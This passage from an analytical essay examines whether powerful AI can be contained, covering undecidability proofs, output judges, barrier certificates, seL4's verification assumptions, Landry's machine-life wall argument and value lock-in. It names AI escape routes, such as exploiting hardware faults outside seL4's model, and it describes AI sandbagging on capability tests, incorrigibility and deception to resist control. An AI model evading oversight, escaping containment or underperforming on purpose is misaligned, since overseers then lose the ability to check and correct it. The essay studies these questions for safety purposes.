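If the problem is that some programs might run forever, one solution is to build AIs that always stop. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network already does, because it performs a fixed number of calculations for each answer. If its input is *L* bits long, a checker could try all 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs and judge every output. This makes it decidable whether the AI is harmful, but the check is far too slow to be practical. An input of 300 bits, about 37 characters of text, has roughly 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

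AI agents bring back the halting problem because an agent runs a network in a loop, feeding each output back in until the task is done, and people may not know in advance when that will be. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues concede that this only makes it possible to decide whether the AI is safe. The AI can still do a lot of harm before the counter stops it.

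Limiting how long programs may run doesn't make checking them quick either. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for *T* steps, any checker that is always right must take roughly *T* steps on some of them. For those programs, it can do no better than to run them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and see what happens. Every real computer has finite memory, but that helps just as little, because a machine with *m* bits of memory has 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible states.

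Melo and colleagues make a more practical suggestion, which is to filter the AI's outputs instead of predicting its behavior. A second program, the judge, checks each output before it is released and replaces any that fails the check with a harmless default. Every output that gets through has therefore passed the judge, however clever the AI is. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. A judge that checks one output at a time might also pass the instructions for a weapon if they were split into enough harmless-looking pieces.

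These guarantees apply to an AI that has not changed since people checked it. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses Rice's theorem again to show that no general method can determine in advance whether an AI's changes to itself will preserve its safety. People could allow only changes from a list they had proved safe, which would limit the AI's ability to improve, or halt the AI after each change to check it again, which would cause a delay each time.

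### Refusing whatever the checker cannot verify

A checker can err by passing a harmful program or by refusing a harmless one. The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and never makes either mistake, but one that never passes a harmful program is easy to build, because it can refuse everything. The usefulness of a cautious checker depends on how many harmless programs it would have to refuse.

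Cautious keepers could also set a deadline and block the action if the checker hasn't finished by then. This deals with a practical complaint from Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the impossibility proof. He says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* that a checker might never finish, so its users wouldn't know whether it was still analysing the threat, and he concludes that this makes it unusable.

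Software engineers already use checkers like this. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core through eBPF, which includes a verifier that rejects any program it can't prove safe. In another approach, proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its safety, and the computer that receives it only has to check the proof. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so the harder task falls to whoever wrote the program, which could be the AI. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the AI can't take a safe action if the proof that the action is safe is too complex for the checker.

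A checker that never passes an unsafe program can't pass every harmless one either. For any such checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a harmless program, about as long as the checker, that it can't pass. The program searches for a certificate from the checker that the program is harmless, and opens a safe if it finds one. The checker can't issue that certificate, because the program would then open the safe, so the program searches forever and the safe stays shut.

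Refusing that program loses nothing useful, but a cautious checker can also refuse useful programs. In one of Pérez-Acle's experiments, a crude rule refused every model that contained the forbidden operation anywhere, even where the model would never reach it. The rule passed 71.9% of the safe models with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. In another experiment, better methods certified 98.2% of nearly half a million very short programs as safe and made no errors. Nobody has a comparable figure for a superintelligence. Its most valuable plans might well be the hardest to verify, and its owners would then be under pressure to relax the rules.

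Even a very cautious checker needs a definition of harm. In the proofs, harm is a single labelled operation, which is convenient for mathematics but nothing like real life. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, includes this difficulty in a list of five limits on control:

- **Incomputability** is the result of Alfonseca and colleagues.
- **Incompleteness** comes from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute.
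- **Unverifiability** means that a system generally can't prove its own reasoning sound, so an AI can't fully certify a more powerful successor.
- **Incorrigibility** is the tendency of an AI to resist correction when correction would interfere with its goals.
- **Indeterminacy** is the lack of any agreed moral code that people could write down as rules.

Haider concludes that complete control is impossible and that people should spend their effort on managing risk. But complete control here means predicting everything the AI does and keeping it safe in every possible situation, which is far more than a barrier needs. Some of the arguments are also weak. Haider points out that no AI can consistently follow the order "Disobey this order", but that doesn't mean it can't follow the order to stay in its box. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) survey impossibility theorems in *Impossibility Results in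 AI* and conclude more narrowly that such logical limits rule out 100% guarantees of security.

Indeterminacy is a more serious problem for a harm-checker. Haider's example is a self-driving car that can avoid a group of pedestrians only by crashing into a barrier and endangering its passengers. If reasonable people disagree about what the car should do, a checker has no correct answer to compute. Keepers can partly avoid this problem by checking a narrower, exact rule, such as "No more than 20 bits leave this computer," which a program can enforce without a theory of harm.

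### A barrier certificate that never expires

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines such as aircraft, engineers can use a mathematical barrier to prove that a machine that starts in a safe state will never reach an unsafe one. Working out every path the machine could take is usually impractical, so Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, use a function called a barrier certificate instead. The points where this function equals zero separate the unsafe region from every path the machine can take from a safe state.

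The engineer then only has to check what happens at the edge of a region. Suppose a function *h* is positive inside the region and zero at its edge. Under the test in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), *h* must not be decreasing anywhere on the edge, so the machine never moves outwards there. A region that passes is forward invariant, which *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines to mean that a machine that starts inside always stays inside.

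For example, suppose a machine is at position *x* on a track. A spring pulls it towards zero, and an AI can push it in either direction with a force *u* of at most 1. Its velocity is *x*′ = −*x* + *u*, and people are safe as long as it stays between −2 and 2. At *x* = 2, the spring contributes −2 and the AI can add at most 1, so the velocity is at most −1 and the machine moves back towards the middle. At *x* = −2, the velocity is at least +1, so it also moves back. The certificate *h* = 4 − *x*² rises at a rate of at least 4 at both edges, so the machine can never leave that range.

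This proof doesn't depend on the AI's goals or intelligence. However long a superintelligence spent choosing *u*, it couldn't get past 2, because it can't push hard enough. Within the model the hazard is exactly zero every year, so the cumulative hazard is also zero. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this proof, because the proof only has to work for one known machine, not all programs.

Now suppose the model left out a steady wind that adds a push of 2. If the AI pushes the same way with *u* = 1, the velocity becomes −*x* + 3 and the machine moves towards 3. Starting from zero, it passes 2 after about 1.1 units of time. The proof was correct, but it applied only to a machine with no wind.

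Leaving a margin helps. In this example the barrier would have held against any unmodelled push of up to 1. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows more generally that under disturbances, a larger region can still be invariant. With the wind, the machine can never get beyond 3, so people who stayed beyond that line would be safe. But if random pushes keep coming and have no maximum size, the machine will eventually cross any line. For random disturbances, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* gives an upper limit on the probability of reaching the unsafe region instead of a guarantee.

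Engineers can also use certificates to supervise a controller they don't trust. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, describes a design in which an advanced but unverified controller runs the machine until a safety violation is imminent. A simpler controller, which engineers have proved safe, then takes over. The certificate identifies the states from which the simple controller can still recover. An AI could run a chemical plant this way, provided sensors could measure the dangers, such as unsafe temperatures and pressures.

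The method is much harder to apply to an AI's general abilities. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes keeping AI capability below a ceiling with limits on electrical power and automatic shutdowns. Its guarantees require measuring capability as a single number, calculated from performance on a fixed set of tests. An AI could stay under the ceiling and still have dangerous abilities that the tests don't cover, or it could deliberately do badly on the tests.

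### What the proofs about seL4 assume

The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how much can be proved about software on a real computer. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which parts of memory and which devices each program can use. seL4 is very small, with fewer than 10,000 lines of code when its developers first verified it. Their computer-checked proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. For some types of processor, the proof extends to the binary code that the machine runs. The developers stress that a proof, unlike testing, can show that there are no bugs.

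If keepers ran an AI on top of the seL4 kernel, they could rely on the kernel's proof without understanding the AI. That makes the proof more useful for containment than one about the AI, which would be out of date after every upgrade. But it wouldn't prevent a keeper from giving the AI access to something dangerous, because the kernel enforces whatever permissions people set.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions on which all this depends. The hardware has to work as the model predicts, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on one type of processor have to be correct, as do about 1,200 lines that start the system up. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the model, and the developers know that real hardware has others, including timing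 channels of the kind Lampson worried about. A cosmic ray that changes a bit in memory can also invalidate the predictions.

seL4's developers regard this list as a strength, because it replaces thousands of lines of code that people would have to trust with a few specific things to examine. They also think that further proofs could remove many of the items, though some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. They are right on both counts, but the list would be just as useful to an AI that wanted to escape. A cosmic ray hits memory at random, while an AI could search for the one fault that matters. It would have little reason to attack the verified code when it could look for a flawed chip or a badly behaved device. The rate at which a kernel fails in ordinary use may therefore greatly understate how often it would fail with a superintelligence inside.

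So a barrier that never fails is logically possible, and the hard part is making sure its model matches the world. Somebody has to keep checking this for as long as the barrier is in use, because keepers replace chips and add devices, and the AI may learn to do things that the model leaves out. The more of the world the barrier covers, the more there is to check. seL4 covers one computer, and its assumptions fit on a page. A barrier that protected people's air, water and food would need a model of how machines affect all of them, and nobody has one that is anywhere near as complete as seL4's.

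## A wall between machines and living things

A much bigger barrier would divide the Earth, with self-sustaining machines on one side and people on the other, along with the air, water, plants and animals people depend on. In the dialogue *No People as Pets*, the philosopher Forrest Landry argues that people would need such a wall to survive, but that it is bound to fail.

### The argument in "No People as Pets"

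Roman Yen's summary for general readers, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, uses "AGI" for any machine that can expand itself and has no limits on the decisions it makes. This is narrower than the usual meaning, since an AI could match people at intellectual work and still depend on them for chips and electricity. The argument has six steps:

1. Machines and living things need different temperatures, chemicals and amounts of energy, so each needs surroundings that the other can't live in.
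2. Without a barrier, the machines take the matter that both need. Nothing in nature eats machines, so nothing holds them back.
3. People are too weak to maintain the barrier against machines, so the machines have to maintain it themselves.
4. The barrier has to be perfect for all time, because one momentary pinhole could let through a machine that copies itself until all living things are gone.
5. The machines would do this work only in exchange for something. All trade comes down to physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and people have nothing to offer machines in any of the three.
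6. The machines therefore have no reason to keep the barrier, and life on Earth ends.

According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry considers it guaranteed that AGI will not serve human interests, and he calls it the final ecological hazard. That is a very strong claim to rest on a chain of premises. A reader who gave each of the first five steps an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, would give the conclusion about a 33% chance, which is still alarming but far from a guarantee.

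### Heat, rust and land

Yen bases the incompatibility on chemistry. Carbon compounds generally react between −100 and 500°C, and silica, the main ingredient of sand, between 500 and 3,000°C. People also need oxygen and water, which make machines rust.

However, the high temperatures are needed only inside factories, and manufacturers already melt silicon at about 1,400°C a short drive from people's homes. Yen concedes in a note that machines run better in the cold once they are built. Preventing rust is also a poor reason to strip the atmosphere of its oxygen, which amounts to about a million billion tonnes. Sealing the machines would be much cheaper.

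James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that living things help keep the Earth habitable, came to the opposite conclusion in *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings to replace people as the Earth's most intelligent inhabitants, but thought both would need the planet to stay cool. Plants and other organisms help prevent overheating as the Sun slowly brightens, so the machines would have a reason to preserve them. He put the upper limit for both kinds of life at around 50°C, because above that temperature a planet covered in oceans becomes destructive to machines too.

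If Lovelock is right, the machines wouldn't let the oceans boil, but people need a much cooler planet than that. The Earth's average surface temperature is now about 15°C. People die within hours in fully humid air at 35°C, which most computers can tolerate. A planet that averaged 30°C would suit Lovelock's machines and be deadly to people across much of the tropics. The organisms that keep the Earth cool are mostly plants and algae, so machines could look after those and neglect people.

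A wall wouldn't stop heat either. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Suppose machines raised energy use by 3% a year, using sources such as nuclear fusion that add new heat. Energy use would reach 1% of the absorbed sunlight in about 140 years and warm the planet by very roughly 2°C. After another century of the same growth, the added heat would be 19 times as large. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry gives a similar timescale for harm, saying it might not show up within a few decades but would over hundreds of years.

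People would therefore need to limit how much energy the machines used, as well as where they used it. People could measure total energy use as a single number, like the number of bits leaving a sealed computer, but enforcing the limit would be much harder.

Yen also expects machines to want the atoms in living things. Those atoms are hardly worth collecting, because all living things make up less than a ten-millionth of the mass of the Earth's crust. It is more plausible that machines would compete with living things for land and sunlight. People have wiped out many species by taking over their habitat, without wanting the animals for anything. So the first two steps still hold in a weaker form: machines that keep growing on Earth eventually crowd people out, unless they prefer to grow in space.

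The claim that only machines could maintain the wall is harder to assess. Yen argues that the wall would need hard, silicon-based materials, and that living things don't have enough energy to stop machines from breaking through. But a hard wall doesn't have to be intelligent. Dutch engineers use sand, clay and concrete to hold back the North Sea, which has far more energy than they do. Unlike the sea, though, machines could look for weak points. Human guards would probably lose to machines that were cleverer than people and had far more energy. They would have a better chance if they started guarding the wall while the machines still needed human factories.

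### Why one pinhole need not be fatal

Yen gives two reasons why the wall would have to be perfect. A gap could let air, water or food out or poisons in, and it could let in a machine that copies itself. The harm from a lost resource or a poison depends on the size of the gap. A small gas leak harms a small area, and people can plug it. Only a self-copying machine could make a pinhole as dangerous as a large hole.

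Jim Rutt, the podcast's host, objected that engineers can't guarantee that a bridge is safe either, so they reduce the risk until it is safe enough to use. Landry replied that engineers have models that predict what a bridge will do, whereas Rice's theorem means that people can't even approximately predict what an AI will do. The theorem doesn't imply this, since people can still verify particular programs. Landry is more convincing when he points out that nobody has a model of AI as good as an engineer's model of a bridge.

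Even without such a model, arithmetic shows when a pinhole would be fatal. Suppose each intruder leaves an average of *m* successors before people destroy it or it breaks down. The simplest assumption is that this number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent random events. Let *s* be the chance that an intruder's line never dies out. The line dies out only if every successor's line does, which has probability *e*<sup>−*ms*</sup>, so *s* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*ms*</sup>. If *m* is 1 or less, the only solution is *s* = 0.

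| Average successors per intruder | Chance that one intruder establishes itself | Chance that at least one of ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 80% | over 99.9% |

Machines that get through the wall can spread indefinitely only if each leaves more than one successor on average. Below that, the damage is limited. With an average of 0.5 successors, an intruder and all its descendants total two machines on average, and with 0.9 they total ten. People don't need to stop every intruder at the wall if they can keep the average below one behind it by patrolling, destroying machines quickly and denying them parts and electricity.

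Speed matters too. At an average of 1.1, it takes about 97 generations to get from a hundred machines to a million, and at 1.5 it takes 23. A robot that has to build mines, refineries and chip factories before it can make another robot might need years for each generation, and it would be hard to miss. A program can copy itself in seconds if it finds suitable computers, and a modern economy behind the wall would have millions of them. To keep the average below one, people might have to give up most of their computers, or use ones that can't run programs from outside. Neither Landry nor Yen discusses this sacrifice, but it could be the biggest drawback of living behind such a wall.

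The calculation assumes that intruders don't get better at spreading. Suppose defences hold the average at 0.9, but each new copy has a 1% chance of finding a trick that raises the average for its descendants to 1.5. A single intruder then has about a 4% chance of establishing itself. If one intruder got through every ten years, the wall would last about 250 years on average. Intelligent machines might well find tricks more often than this assumes. So Yen is wrong that the first pinhole would certainly be the end, but defences behind the wall would have to keep improving for it to last.

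### The sterile-fly barrier in Panama

Governments have already run a barrier against something that copies itself. The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of living animals, and its larvae eat the animals' flesh. Potter (2026) explains in *The Fall and Rise of Screwworm* that aircraft drop millions of sterile males to control it. Females mate only once, so those that mate with a sterile male leave no offspring. The US and its neighbours used this method to push the fly south to the Darién Gap, the jungle between Panama and Colombia. They then continued dropping sterile flies there to keep it in South America.

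The barrier held from 2006 until about 2022, although flies often got through it. *Democrats' and Republicans' Screwworm Blame Spin* (2026) quotes Paul Kaiser, a geneticist who helped to run two sterile-fly plants, as saying that people smuggle infested animals into the Darién from Colombia every year. *New World Screwworm Outbreak in Central America and Mexico*, a page from the US animal-health agency APHIS, reports that Panama averaged 25 cases a year. A female can lay up to 3,000 eggs, so any of these cases could in theory have started an epidemic, but none did because too few of the flies' offspring went on to breed. When screwworm turned up in Florida in 2016, far behind the barrier, officials eradicated it with more sterile flies.

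A simple model shows how such a barrier can fail. Suppose that each wild female would leave five breeding daughters if there were no sterile males. With nine sterile males for every fertile one, only one female in ten mates with a fertile male, so the average falls to 0.5 daughters per female and the flies die out. If the sterile males become only a third as good at attracting females, nine of them count as three. One female in four then mates with a fertile male, and the average rises to 1.25, so the population grows. The same thing happens if the sterile males remain just as attractive but the number of wild flies triples. A fixed supply of sterile flies can therefore stop a small invasion but fail against a larger one.

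Nobody has established exactly why the real barrier failed, but both of these problems may have contributed. By 2022 the Panama plant had been breeding the same strain for 16 years, though entomologists say it should have replaced the strain at least every eight. David Taylor, an entomologist at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, suspects that the sterile males had become worse at competing for mates, but stresses that this is only a suspicion. The plant tested the flies' basic functions but had no direct way to test how well they performed in the wild. APHIS told Salon (*We once rid the US of this nasty parasite*, 2025) that new farms had appeared in the barrier zone and people were moving more cattle into it. That would have given wild flies more animals to breed on.

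In 2023 Panama had more than 6,500 screwworm cases. There was little spare capacity to respond because a second plant, in Mexico, had closed in 2012, when governments thought they had the fly under control. Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026) reports that the body running the barrier decided in April 2023 to raise production from 20 million flies a week to 100 million. Reaching that target took 19 months, and by then the fly had reached Mexico. Scientific American's *Flesh-Eating Screwworm Parasites Are Headed to the U.S.* points out that Central America widens to the north, which makes the fly harder to control.

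The US confirmed its first screwworm case of the outbreak on June 3, 2026. By November 9, according to Reuters, it had 120 cases and Mexico had about 51,000. Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, reports that officials had confirmed more than half of the US cases in the previous 30 days. Mexico and Panama together produce about 150 million sterile flies a week, but experts recommend 500 million to push the screwworm back beyond Panama. A plant in Texas should start production in spring 2027. Meanwhile, the Panama plant's flies are going to the Texas border.

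A barrier with regular leaks kept out a fast-breeding pest for about 16 years, which counts against the claim that a single leak is fatal. But its eventual failure supports Landry's worry about upkeep. Years of success led governments to close a plant and let a strain grow old, so the hazard probably rose while the barrier was still holding. A wall against machines would also face two problems that the fly barrier didn't. Machines could work out which factory to sabotage, which flies can't do. Landry's wall would also rely on machines to guard it against themselves, whereas the people who dropped the sterile flies wanted to keep the pest out.

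### What people could offer in trade

Yen argues that the machines would do this job only for payment, and that people would have nothing to sell them. Human bodies are weaker than machines and use energy less efficiently, human minds would be slower, and machines don't reproduce the way people do.

People and machines can both gain from trade even if the machines are better at everything. The economist David Ricardo explained why in 1817, using what economists now call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 100 designs or carry out 10 inspections, while a person can produce one design or carry out one inspection. The machine gives up 10 designs for each inspection it carries out, while the person gives up only one. If the machine gives the person 5 designs in exchange for an inspection, it ends up with 5 more designs than if it had done the inspection itself.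 The person gets 5 designs for an hour's work instead of 1.

The gain of five designs may be too small to matter, though, since it equals three minutes of the machine's time. If explaining the job to a slow human and checking the result takes longer than that, the machine is better off doing the inspection itself.

The person may not earn enough to live on either. The machine would never pay more than 10 designs for an inspection, so someone who does ten a day can earn at most what the machine produces in an hour. A tenth of a hectare of good farmland can feed one person on a frugal diet. Covered with solar panels, it could supply about 10 kilowatts on average, enough to run ten one-kilowatt machines around the clock, or 240 machine-hours a day. Even if nine tenths of their output went on paying for the panels and the machines, the machines could still offer 24 times as much for the land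 as the person could, so the person would starve despite the gains from trade.

Yen's three markets leave out income from property. This is a serious omission, because people with no useful work to sell could live on rent from land they owned. But the machines would have to respect the owners' rights. Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than working alone, not that it is better than stealing. In the example, buying ten inspections a day at 5 designs each saves the machine half an hour. Taking the land would gain it a net 24 machine-hours a day, nearly 50 times as much.

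Something else would have to deter theft. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that AIs with no legal way to pursue their goals have a reason to deceive people and resist control, and that a suitable legal framework would give them a reason not to rebel or steal. This seems right for AIs about as powerful as the institutions that enforce the law, but it is much less reassuring once machines run the courts and the police.

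A reader of *Designing for perpetual control* suggested that machines might still protect people out of self-interest. A long-lived AI can't be sure that it will always be among the strongest, so it might support rights for every individual, however weak, as insurance for itself. Those rights could cover people too. The reader admitted that this works only if long-lived individuals hold much of the power among the machines. The reply was that people have very different physical needs from machines, and that a fairly small group of machines could harm people even if others cared about them.

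Every legal system has to deal with a minority who would rather steal, and a strong majority can stop them, so the point about a small group isn't decisive. The different needs of machines and people are a bigger problem. Machines could grant each other equal rights and still leave people out, or protect people's property but let the air get too hot for humans.

People could also be useful because they differ from machines. *Living with AGI* suggests that an AGI might keep a small population of human caretakers as a backup in case of catastrophe. This makes some sense, because a disaster that disabled every computer might leave people unharmed. But a commenter replied that sealed machines with plenty of redundancy would be more robust than people and their politics. Even if the commenter is wrong, an AGI would need only enough people to do the job, and it would decide how they lived.

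### Metabolism and alignment

The trade argument therefore gives people little protection, and Yen is mostly right to distrust it. But the argument matters only if payment is the machines' only reason to keep the wall. A reader of Yen's summary objected that it restates the ordinary alignment problem. Alignment researchers already accept that an AI won't look after people just because they are useful to it. They want to build one that cares about people anyway, and the summary doesn't show that this is impossible. The reader also questioned the definition of AGI as a machine with no limits on its decisions, since nobody has to build one.

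Landry answered that alignment depends on metabolism, the way a being gets energy and materials from its surroundings and uses them. An agent needs energy to pursue a goal, and it has to spend some of that energy keeping itself going. He says two agents will come to want the same surroundings if they live on the same things, and different surroundings if they don't. He calls this a general theory of alignment convergence. Machines use a much wider range of elements and energies than living things do, so he concludes that their goals must diverge from ours whatever their designers intended.

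This answers the objection by giving a reason why an AI that cared about people at first might stop. But the theory is doubtful. Beings that need the same things often fight over them. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same metabolism, yet Yen mentions in the summary that humans outcompeted chimpanzees for resources. Beings with different metabolisms can also depend on each other. Plants live on sunlight and carbon dioxide and release the oxygen that animals breathe. Some deep-sea worms have no gut and live on food made by bacteria inside them, which get their energy from chemicals in the water.

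Those partnerships lasted because each side gained from them, so Landry could return to the question of trade and reply that machines would gain nothing from people. But to show that machines would therefore abandon people, he also has to show that any concern for people built into them would wear away, however carefully it was designed. He thinks it would, because machines that spend resources on people would lose out to machines that don't. This argument relies on selection among many competing machines, so it is much weaker if a single AI guards the wall and prevents competitors from arising.

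## An AI that guards the wall itself

Suppose a single AI guards the wall and starts out wanting to protect people, as its designers intended. Landry still expects it to fail eventually, and so does Remmelt Ellen, who has written many summaries of Landry's work for AI researchers.

They base this on substrate-needs convergence, the theory that selection will push self-sustaining machines to remake the environment for their own material needs, whatever goals they began with. Will Petillo, who hosts meetings for newcomers to the campaign group PauseAI, set out the theory in nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. Petillo tried there only to show that the argument is plausible, and took no position on whether it is true. The introduction to Petillo's essay series, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, is bolder and calls a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with living things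 "impossible in principle".

### The nine steps

In plain words, the chain runs as follows:

1. No system, however intelligent, can sense, predict or control everything around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that even the AI doesn't foresee.
3. As a result, some parts of the AI will eventually act to grow more than the AI intended.
4. Selection favours the parts that grow over the parts that serve the AI's original goals.
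5. Preserving those goals against selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. The original goals gradually give way to whatever best meets the parts' own needs.
7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life need incompatible surroundings.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. The AI therefore keeps expanding and, as a side effect, eventually destroys all life on Earth.

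Landry's argument about the wall also relies on steps seven and eight, and they hold at least in the weaker form that machines which keep growing on Earth eventually crowd people out. The new claim is that a well-meaning AI can't stop itself from growing.

The argument applies even to a single AI because Petillo treats it as a population of parts. Petillo counts small changes to these parts, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit, and bigger ones, such as a part learning code from its surroundings or somebody connecting old components in a new way. If a change happens to make a part last longer or spread further, that kind of part becomes more common, even though nobody chose it.

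Petillo compares this with cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that become cancerous, but a few resist it and kill the body they live in. An AI might do better than an immune system because it is intelligent, or worse because it is bigger and more complicated. Parts that grow might also strengthen the whole AI, whereas a tumour weakens its host, so the AI could have less reason to remove them. Petillo leaves open which effect would be strongest.

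Biology gives some grounds for hope. An elephant has many times more cells than a person, and any of them could turn cancerous, yet elephants die of cancer less often than people. They have about 20 copies of a gene that helps stop damaged cells from multiplying, while people have one. So protection can keep up with size, at least from people to elephants. But elephants still get cancer, and their defences only have to last about 60 years.

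### Two lenses of control

People who reject the theory usually point out that engineers run very complicated systems that rarely fail. Petillo answers in *Lenses of Control* that they are thinking about the wrong kind of failure, and describes two ways of looking at control.

Through the wide-to-narrow lens, a designer surveys a whole field, picks a goal and builds something to achieve it. An error is a failure to meet that goal, such as a plane crash. Through the narrow-to-wide lens, the designer sees only a small part of the world and builds something whose consequences reach far beyond it. Some of those consequences later change what designers want. Engineers have been good at preventing jet crashes but have made much less effort to control how jets affect society. Military uses have probably influenced which jets they design next. The plough produced more food, which led to dense populations,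 powerful elites and large wars, and these drove people to invent more technology.

Refrigerators are a cleaner example. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as coolants because they don't burn and aren't poisonous, unlike the chemicals they replaced. By the wide-to-narrow standard, they were a great success. Nobody had asked what CFCs would do in the upper atmosphere. In 1974, two chemists worked out that they would destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light.

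That supports Petillo's claim that designers miss things outside their slice of the world. But governments agreed in 1987 to phase CFCs out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. People missed the danger for over 40 years but still had time to respond, because the damage built up slowly and they could measure it.

Petillo would reply that people had a reason to fix the ozone layer, and that an AI lacks this reason. Humans depend on the living world, so there is always some pressure on them to stop before they ruin it. Machines don't depend on it, and their own needs push them toward ruining it. Petillo gives this answer to the objection that the same theory implies humanity is doomed even without AI, and it identifies a real difference.

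This difference is weaker if the AI wants to protect people. Such an AI would have a reason to act as soon as it noticed the ozone thinning, and it could notice much sooner than people did. Petillo therefore has to show that the AI would lose this motive or fail despite it.

### Step five

Ellen and readers who doubt the theory agree that this depends mainly on step five. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo describes the gap between the control an AI needs and the control it can have as "a difference in kind, not a difference in degree". On this view, a cleverer AI with more computers would still fall short. Petillo does not prove this step, and writes that a proof is "beyond the scope of this post".

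When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen didn't supply one. He asked instead whether readers would recognise a proof in an unfamiliar analytical language, and mentioned Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Bell's theorem in quantum physics as precedents. He said there was no point in moving on to the formal reasoning until people had grasped the overall shape of the argument.

The precedents don't help Ellen much. Bell's paper was six pages long, and the mathematician John von Neumann understood Gödel's first theorem quickly enough to derive the second himself within weeks. Bell and Gödel both wrote in terms that specialists already used. To check Landry's reasoning in its original form, a reader would need his 517-page book *An Immanent Metaphysics*. One critic, who looked through a shorter version and some 50 pages of Landry's articles, complained that Landry uses words such as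 "proof", "theorem" and "axiom" in nonstandard senses. The critic found the articles fairly coherent but far too confident.

Ellen has conceded some of this. He and Landry now write "formal reasoning" instead of "proof", and he agrees that it would be a red flag if Landry insisted on researchers learning his framework first. Ellen also points out, correctly, that software engineers prove things in notations that most mathematicians don't use, but other engineers can check those proofs, often by computer. Landry may still be right, but outsiders have no proof they can examine, so they should treat step five as a hypothesis.

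Petillo offers an intuition about prediction rather than a proof. A gas in a sealed container is easy to predict because the random movements of its atoms average out, but three bodies orbiting each other are hard to predict because tiny measurement errors grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, no model of it will stay accurate for long, however good the AI is at modeling.

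However, a system can be impossible to predict far ahead and still be easy to control. The James Webb Space Telescope is part of a three-body problem, since the Sun and the Earth both pull on it. It circles a point in space where any small error in its path doubles in a little over two weeks, so nobody could aim it once and leave it there for ten years. Its controllers measure where it is and correct its path about every three weeks, and it has enough fuel to continue for roughly two decades. An AI guarding people wouldn't need to foresee the next million years, provided it could detect each problem in time to fix it.

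The living world has vastly more quantities to control than the few in a telescope. Petillo may be right that there are too many to control, but that would be a difference in degree.

### Storing values for a million years

Other writers expect the opposite danger, that an AI's values could last too long. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve almost any set of values perfectly and to build institutions that pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. The paper assumes that people have made AIs with the intended goals and that most of the world's economic and military powers back the institution. Such an institution could be a guardian of humanity or a permanent tyranny.

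The argument starts with error correction, which means storing information with redundancy so that damage can be detected and undone. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly and restore every copy to the majority version. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one in a million chance of being corrupted between checks. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two are corrupted, which happens about 3 times in a trillion checks. With five, at least three have to be corrupted, which happens about once in 10<sup>17</sup> checks.

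An AI's values might take up a lot of space, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing them as whole minds. For a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, that somebody checks once a day, the arithmetic gives these results:

| Copies | Chance of losing a given bit at one check | Bits lost in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 in 10<sup>12</sup> | about 9 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 10<sup>17</sup> | about 29,000 |
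| 7 | 3.5 in 10<sup>23</sup> | about 0.1 |
| 9 | 1.3 in 10<sup>28</sup> | about 0.0000004 |

Nine copies would probably preserve every bit for a billion years. More efficient codes need less storage, and similar methods also protect calculations. If an AI repeats each part of a calculation on separate hardware and takes the most common answer, the number of repetitions has to grow only with the logarithm of the calculation's length.

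As with stacked barriers, a shared cause of failure can destroy every copy at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would spread the copies around the world to protect them from local disasters, but a faulty repair program would be harder to guard against. If each daily check had a one in a billion chance of overwriting every copy with the same mistake, the values would last about 2.7 million years on average, whether there were nine copies or nine thousand.

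Formation Research, a group that studies how to prevent harmful lock-in, accepts that digital values could last indefinitely. It finds this so worrying that it suggests adding random noise to an AI that has taken control, in the hope of weakening its control. It also notes that nobody had worked explicitly on this part of the theory since Forethought introduced it.

### Correct bits and harmful effects

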